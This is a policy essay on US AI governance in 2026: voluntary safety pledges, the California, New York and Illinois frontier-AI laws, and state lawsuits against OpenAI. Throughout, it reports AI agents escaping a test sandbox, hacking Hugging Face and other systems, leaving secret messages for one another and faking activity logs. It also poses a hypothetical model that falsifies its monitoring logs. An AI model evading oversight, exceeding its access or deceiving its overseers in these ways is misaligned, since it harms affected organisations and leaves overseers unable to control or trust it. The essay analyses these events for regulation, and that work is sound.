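In September 2026, though, OpenAI began a costly pause that no law required. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Rugaber and colleagues report that it also halted the rollout of a new model on September 28. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)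 reports that he also said OpenAI would postpone its stock offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Eleven days is a long time for a company to pause the work its future depends on, and OpenAI deserves some credit for doing so. But the company was already under scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack, and another accident then might have hurt it far more than a pause. It's hard to know whether OpenAI would have paused without that scrutiny.

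### Why some promises hold

A company has several reasons to keep its voluntary commitments even if nobody can sue it for breaking one. Banks and hospitals don't want to buy from a supplier with a reputation for lying. Researchers who joined because of a company's safety policy may resign or go to the newspapers if it drops the policy. A scandal may lead Congress to pass the law the company hoped to avoid. According to Duball, Anthropic warns investors in its draft prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products, so these companies' lawyers, as well as their ethicists, have a reason to ask for caution.

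These pressures only work if someone is likely to notice a broken promise. Imagine that a company could gain $3 billion by skipping the tests it had promised and releasing a model two months early. If the public found out, it would lose $5 billion in customers, staff and legal costs. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost of breaking the promise is

0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion

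and a company that cared only about money would skip the tests. With an 80 percent chance the expected cost is $4 billion, and it would run them. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that publishing audit findings could matter as much as a fairly large fine. They also show what competition does. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the gain from going early might rise from $3 billion to $6 billion, and then even certain discovery would not be enough.

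Executives care about more than money, and several seem sincerely worried about their own products. But those who are worried can convince themselves that the world is better off if they win.

### The White House's defense and Tom Wheeler's criticism

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and gave a practical reason for relying on it: the models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to "get into" them. He added that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who used the models for harm. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and likened the lunch to the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where 44 countries met to plan the postwar economy.

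Trump is right about the complexity. A government inspector at OpenAI today would need the company's engineers to explain most of what she saw. But the Accord relies on outside auditors to judge whether a company's controls work, so its signatories must believe that competent outsiders can do this. If so, those outsiders could do the same work for a regulator. The FBI is also better suited to dealing with criminals who misuse a model than with a model that breaks into another company during a test, when it may be unclear whether any person has committed a crime.

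Other defenders make a more modest claim. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" and something the whole industry could agree on. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that innovation also includes better safety techniques. This view has some merit, since the companies agreed on the Accord within about a week, while Congress has failed to agree on a bill in three years. The four layers could serve as a first draft of that bill.

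Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves AI companies free to define "the scope and scale of their own oversight". In an earlier essay on the administration's national AI framework, he wrote that "power does not regulate itself". The Brookings Institution, which published both essays, receives donations from Google, Amazon and Meta.

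In the summer of 2026, AI executives offered the G7 governments a common system for setting standards. Wheeler argued in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the governments should accept, provided that they and civil society help write the standards and that somebody can enforce them. The same approach seems right for the Accord. Its four layers are mostly sensible, but each company decides for itself what goes into them.

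Eric Barbry, a French lawyer who spoke to AFP, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply with a voluntary code, and noted that an audit does not stop an incident. But he thought companies can't simply ignore such a code, especially when calls for regulation are growing. A judge or legislator can later hold a company to a standard that it once described as essential.

### Codes with a law behind them

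Industry rules can have force if a government backs them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join that authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules, and the authority can fine members or expel them from the business. An AI body without a statute behind it could also expel a developer, but that would not stop the developer from operating as before.

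The European Union already has a voluntary code of this sort for AI. Its *Code of Practice* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, including the duty to assess and reduce severe risks from the most powerful models. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Amazon and Microsoft, which stayed out of the Accord, both signed the European code. Meta refused to sign it, a year before Zuckerberg drafted the American one.

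## State laws written for frontier developers

State law has partly backed American developers' promises since January 1, 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. The act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, and Illinois enacted a third law in July 2026. AEI's comparison of state frontier laws in late October covered only these three states.

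### What the 2024 veto removed

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or $500 million in damage, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and allowed the state to seek an injunction.

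Under SB 1047, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum fine would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one.

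Eight of California's members of Congress opposed SB 1047, writing to Governor Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical". OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill too. In his veto message, Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He was right that some smaller models could be dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with high revenue.

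SB 53 kept published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, the audits and the kill switch.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. It's less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, since an annual audit might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment or might have taken place before the weakness existed. Representative Ro Khanna said he didn't regret opposing SB 1047 because federal regulation would be better, but Congress hasn't passed any, which weakens his argument.

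### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that had raised billions of dollars but had almost no revenue would stay in the lower tier and would not need a framework.

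The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines much as the FRONTIER Act later did, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. If a model hacked a bank and cut its market value by $50 billion but did only $300 million in other damage, the incident would be well below the $1 billion threshold.

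A large developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models its own staff use. But the company chooses the content. A California Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it uses none.

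The act also requires the company to "comply with" its framework, so a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks California law, where in 2025 it would have broken only a promise. The act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but California can fine a large frontier developer for one.

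A developer can still change its framework. It must review the framework once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge about training in February 2026. The act required the company to explain the change but not to keep the pledge. A developer that wanted to release a model its framework prohibited might be able to rewrite the framework on the day of release and publish the new version four weeks later. The act has no clear rule against this, though it would be embarrassing and a court might not be sympathetic.

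Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers little beyond basic product information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. They can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The report is due when the model is released, so nobody outside the company has a chance to object beforehand.

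Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that a company has a reason to skip or weaken its risk assessments if the law sets no minimum for them. California's framework rule helps a little because it requires a company to describe how it assesses these risks and then follow that description, but the company can comply by describing and carrying out a superficial assessment.

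### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

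The act's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed this group in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The amendments removed contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

A server engineer who notices a model copying itself would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, but SB 53 sets no safety standard, so a dangerous practice may not be illegal. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. "Illusion" seems too harsh a word for the protection given to safety staff, who can now report a danger even if no one has broken a law, but it fairly describes the protection many of their colleagues have.

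### New York's version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. The original would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

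The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of its definitions from California.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Large developers | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Same |
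| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but it must describe their practices "in detail" |
| Transparency report | With each new frontier model; large developers add risk assessments | Same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk |
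| Internal use | Large developers summarize risk assessments every three months or on another schedule they choose | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | Nothing in the act |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and pay the state's costs |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
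| Who enforces the main duties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

Both states require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but each law's main penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but wouldn't face a fine under that clause.

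A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement mostly identifies the company's owners and contact people, and the act doesn't allow officials to reject a company because its models are dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

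The power of New York's new office to write rules could matter much more. The office can consider further reporting requirements, such as additional details after an incident. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can only adopt rules that recognize equivalent federal reporting standards, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the act's definitions. New York might even try to require reports on events like the Hugging Face attack, though a developer could object that the legislature had already decided which incidents to cover.

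The missing whistleblower section may matter less than it seems, because New York's general labor law already protects employees, and many individual contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law covers more people than California's special rule.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Its main addition, described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is that large developers must pay an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. The act also has whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

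Illinois's whistleblower and disclosure duties start on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The wait for frameworks makes little difference to companies that already publish them for California. But because audits are also delayed, no state will require anyone outside a company to check in 2027 whether it follows its framework.

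Particle News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups worried about liability, standards and the effect on open-source developers. The auditors will check only whether a company meets its own commitments, but that should still be useful, because otherwise a state may find out that a developer skipped a promised test only if an employee talks or the company makes a careless statement.

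### An incident on a Monday morning

Suppose that at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model they use to write software has been falsifying the logs used to monitor it. The false logs concealed that the model was probing the control systems of power companies. Nobody told it to do this, it was not being tested for deception, and nobody has been hurt.

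This probably qualifies as a critical safety incident. Both California and New York include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The deadlines are then:

- **Tuesday, March 2, 9:00 a.m.** If the company finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both states have this rule.
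- **Thursday, March 4, 9:00 a.m.** New York's 72 hours run out. Particle News gave the same limit for Illinois, where reports go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.
- **Tuesday, March 16.** California's 15 days run out.

New York's reporting period starts when the company decides that a critical safety incident has happened, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The company therefore can't gain time by postponing its official conclusion. California's period starts when the company "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to dispute the start date.

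Neither law's reporting period starts while the company is unaware of the incident. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own tests, according to KQED. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore comply with both laws and still report an incident very late.

The report can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short, plain description. The company doesn't have to explain how the model got past its controls or say whether it had seen warning signs. Neither act requires the company to stop using the model or warn the power companies, though its own framework or other laws might.

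The public would learn nothing at first, because both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. California's first annual summary after the incident and New York's first summary would both be due in January 2028, and both will contain anonymous, combined information. If a summary said that one developer had reported one case of deception, readers would not know which company's model had done it. The company could publish more, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

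There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model probed a power company could help other attackers, and companies may report more candidly if their reports won't immediately become public. But the operators of other power systems would need some of the details quickly, and neither act requires the state to warn them.

### How large are the fines?

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. The quarter had 92 days, so its revenue per minute was

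$17 billion ÷ (92 × 24 × 60) ≈ $128,000

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation, which would equal about eight minutes of revenue. New York's maximum for a repeat violation would equal about 23 minutes. California's bill had a limit of $10 million before the late amendments. New York's original limit was $30 million, and even that would have been less than four hours' revenue.

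California could allege several violations at once, so a company that skipped a promised test, published a false account of it and then failed to report an accident might face $3 million in penalties. The statute has no rule for counting a failure that lasts for months, so a court might have to decide whether it is one violation or many.

A lawsuit would hurt a developer in ways beyond the fine. The developer would have to hand over internal documents, explain the case to investors, and deal with customers who had relied on its statements. For a company that sells to banks and hospitals, an official finding that it had lied about safety could be very expensive. But the state has to discover the violation first, and the fine alone is far too small to deter a developer from skipping a test if that would bring a release forward by a month.

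### The record so far

California's law has been in force for 11 months, but it's hard to tell how well it is working. Companies publish their frameworks on their own websites instead of filing them with the state, and no California agency appears to have published a count of frameworks or incident reports. The emergency office's first summary of incident reports and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports are due from January 1, 2027. For now, outsiders can't tell whether companies had no reportable incidents or failed to report them.

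At a state hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She added that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had reached its thresholds for reporting an incident.

The first public allegation of a breach came in February. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". Before SB 53, such a dispute would have mainly affected OpenAI's reputation. Now a court could decide it, though the judge would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote itself. California hasn't announced any penalties under SB 53.

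The Hugging Face attack was a much bigger test, and the law's reporting duty failed to work. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, explain why this was at least arguable. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three of them require actual harm:

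- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person is injured or killed as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left deception, the category in the Monday example. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers, or might only have been using every available means to solve the task. The evaluation was designed to test hacking, not to elicit deception, so that part of the definition was arguably met. Arnold and Llerena thought it would be hardest to prove that the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

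Evidence published after Snow spoke strengthens the case for a report. METR's investigation in late August found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception. Hundreds of agents that can break into another company and hide their activity also seem like decent evidence of an increased risk of a very damaging cyberattack. But the emergency office has kept to a narrow view, telling Mission Local that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report every AI-related security breach.

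Anthropic and Meta later disclosed their own incidents, in which models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. SB 53 didn't cover those either, according to Mission Local. A discovery about a model's capabilities may not count as an incident. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Under SB 53, a developer might mention such a finding in its next summary on internal use, but it wouldn't have to file an incident report unless something else happened.

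Arnold and Llerena propose that developers should report events that are likely to change what the government knows about the risks, even if no one has been hurt. That seems clearly better than the current definition, because a law meant to provide early warning isn't much use if it mostly covers disasters that would be on the news anyway. The main drawback of a broader rule would be more trivial reports, which regulators could limit by collecting the less urgent ones every few months.

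In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). When the state sued over the attack in November, the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to every kind of business.

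### Do the three laws make a patchwork?

Companies and federal politicians often complain that state AI laws form a patchwork of conflicting rules. They worry that a developer will have to deal with different definitions, deadlines and agencies in every state, and that the work will grow as more states pass laws. Levi and colleagues also called these laws a patchwork in July.

So far, the texts of the California and New York laws give this complaint little support. They use the same definition of a frontier model, revenue threshold and figures for catastrophic risk, and they list the same ten subjects for a framework. Much of the wording is identical. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety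 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework".

Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's 72-hour deadline and some of its other provisions a "marked departure" from California's law. New York also charges fees and requires a registration statement. But the two laws don't appear to impose conflicting duties. A developer can write one detailed framework, use one report for each model, and send incident reports to every state within 72 hours. The extra paperwork is a small expense for a company with at least $500 million in revenue.

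Both laws also allow for a single federal report. If the state agency finds that a federal law, regulation or guidance document has equivalent or stricter incident-reporting standards, a developer can follow those instead, though New York would still require a copy of the report. This would remove much of the duplication without overriding either state's law, but it covers only incident reports.

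The patchwork complaint is more convincing as a prediction. New York's office can add requirements by regulation, and California's legislature may change its thresholds after the Department of Technology makes its first recommendations, due by January 1, 2027. If one state adopted a capability test while another kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, companies would have to work out separately which models each law covered. The complaint also draws on many state laws about chatbots, hiring and deepfakes, which differ much more from one another. Those differences are a reason to coordinate those laws, but they are weak evidence against the frontier laws, which lawmakers deliberately copied from one another.

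### How much of the federal gap the states fill

The state laws apply to the main developers wherever they train their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California, and New York's act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. A developer in Texas could avoid the act only by giving up its New York users. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few companies would want to leave. The duties in these laws are harder to undo than the White House Accord, although Congress could override them.

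*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, gives the best reason for starting with disclosure. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, but if they wait too long, people may get hurt. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers need while leaving technical choices to the companies, which have most of the expertise. This is a sensible way to begin, but it depends on the evidence reaching the state. In 2026 the most important evidence came from OpenAI's announcement and from investigators it had invited.

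The laws also don't require a developer to show that a model is safe enough to release, and they don't let officials block the release. If a company honestly stated in its transparency report that its new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, but its framework still allowed the model's release, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would prevent the release. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the company had broken its framework, but the acts' penalty clauses don't authorize an order to withdraw the model.

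States would struggle to judge a model's risks even if they had the power to do so, because the NSA's benchmark for hacking ability is classified, as is much of what the government knows about weapons. A California official who reads that a model poses little cyber risk can't check whether the NSA agrees. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

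States can't easily share information with the federal government either. California can pass on incident reports, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries on internal use, which only people with a specific need to know may see. New York's act lets officials share both. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since assessments of unreleased models are probably among the most useful evidence for national security. They also think states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security risks on their own.

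Newsom has begun to reverse some of the effects of his veto of SB 1047. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

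The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists proposals for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and broader incident reporting. Under these proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement.

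These proposals would fill most of the gaps in SB 53, but some would be difficult to carry out. To cap recursive self-improvement, for example, the state would have to decide how much of its own research a company may hand over to AI, and then measure that share from outside the company. Broader incident reporting would be much easier and could come first. Either change would need a new law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will fall to the legislature and his successor.

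## State lawsuits under general law

California's emergency office decided that SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack. In November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack anyway. State attorneys general enforce laws that apply to every kind of business, so they can act against a frontier developer without a statute on AI.

### The laws an attorney general can use

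Every state has a consumer protection law that resembles section 5 of the FTC Act, and most of these laws let the state seek a fine for a first violation. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice counts as unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, and as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, a test much like the FTC's. "Unfair" is vaguer, and California courts have used several tests for it.

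A public nuisance is a condition that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a river or a road. The state can ask a court to order whoever caused it to end it or pay for the cleanup. Some courts have extended this old idea to products. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was poisonous, although selling it was legal at the time.

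Attorneys general also supervise charities to make sure they use their assets for their stated purpose. This gave California and Delaware power over OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and needed both states not to object when it restructured its business in 2025. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced concessions meant to protect the charitable assets and prioritize safety in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Delaware's attorney general said at the time that the committee could halt a release.

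A committee with that power, backed by a state agreement, goes further than anything in SB 53. But its members are part of OpenAI, and the states got the agreement only because OpenAI had been a charity. They have no similar leverage over Google or Meta.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta filed the suit on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business the foundation controls. In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. He also claims that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already left the test environment. OpenAI learned about the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened.

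Bonta mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew its models were skilled hackers that often disobeyed, and still tested them in an environment they could break out of. Foreseeability matters because a defendant can often escape responsibility for harm that no reasonable person could have expected, and harm caused by a "rogue" AI may seem to fit that description.

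This doesn't necessarily conflict with his other claim that the models "do not behave predictably", because courts generally ask whether someone could have expected the kind of harm, rather than the exact sequence of events. A zoo that keeps a tiger behind a weak fence can predict that the tiger may bite someone without knowing whom.

The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim because a court can compare OpenAI's statements about oversight with its records. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Withholding the rest was deceptive only if OpenAI had implied that its list was complete or that such events were rare. The number of incidents is also limited evidence because they may range from trivial to serious.

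For the nuisance claim, Bonta needs to show a continuing danger, since a court can't end an attack that stopped in July. This is probably why he also describes later discoveries. He alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health records, and that they gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI could reply that it has since fixed its test environments, or that a general risk to everyone with a computer is too vague to be a nuisance.

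*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published. The first point could hurt OpenAI's case, because the company will find it harder to argue that the attack came as a surprise if every major developer knew that its agents might misbehave.

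Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, repay money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

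If it instead counted every Californian who had read a misleading statement, and a million had, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual marketing communications.

The suit could also get the state more information from OpenAI. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can penalize a company that refuses.

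The case is at an early stage, and the court does not appear to have ruled on any of the claims. Bonta was still explaining the lawsuit in his newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. That complaint was mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026),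 and wants Altman held personally liable.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing its product without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. He also asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports that he cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked other companies' servers and entered government websites.

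If the court granted this, OpenAI would need a third party's approval even to build a model, a stricter rule than any American statute imposes on a frontier developer. But the phrase "third-party approved" does not specify who the third party would be or what it should require, and a county judge has no federal or state standard to consult.

Florida courts generally grant a temporary injunction only when the party requesting it is likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Uthmeier can make a decent argument that the harm is irreparable. It's harder to see how a suit over ChatGPT's treatment of its users justifies an order about unreleased models in California, and OpenAI could object that one state has no authority to control research in another. No ruling on the request had become public by early December.

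In November, LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that private online safety and consumer groups had also sued five leading AI companies to halt further development.

### Negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm

Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from a test and disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because doctors can't see her records. Her family could sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm the law recognizes.

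*Duty.* Anyone whose activity creates a risk of physical injury generally has to take reasonable care, so the family could probably establish a duty. People who lose only money often can't establish one. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak at Aliso Canyon could not recover lost income through negligence claims, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. By the same reasoning, shops that lost a week's sales when agents took down a payment network might get nothing.

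*Breach.* A well-known test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. If cutting the test environment off from the internet would have cost $5 million and reduced the chance of a $1 billion accident by 2 percentage points, the expected saving is

0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

and skipping the precaution looks careless. For a kind of disaster that has never happened, each side would bring an expert with a different probability, and the jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

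To prove causation, the family must show that reasonable care would have prevented the death. Most of the evidence would be in logs that the developer controls, and the agents may have falsified some of them, as METR found after the Hugging Face attack. Running the test again might not help, because the same model can behave differently each time. The developer could argue that an agent this capable would have defeated the missing precaution too.

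Unlike a claim under the federal hacking law, a negligence claim doesn't require the family to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

Lawsuits over a customer's misuse of a model are harder for plaintiffs to win. A criminal's deliberate act often relieves an earlier careless party of liability, unless the crime was foreseeable. The developer can also argue that the criminal could have got the same help from another model or a library. Prior warnings to the developer make a plaintiff's case much stronger. A woman suing OpenAI over a stalker's use of ChatGPT says that she reported him and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease could rarely give such a warning, because they would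 not have known of the attacker beforehand.

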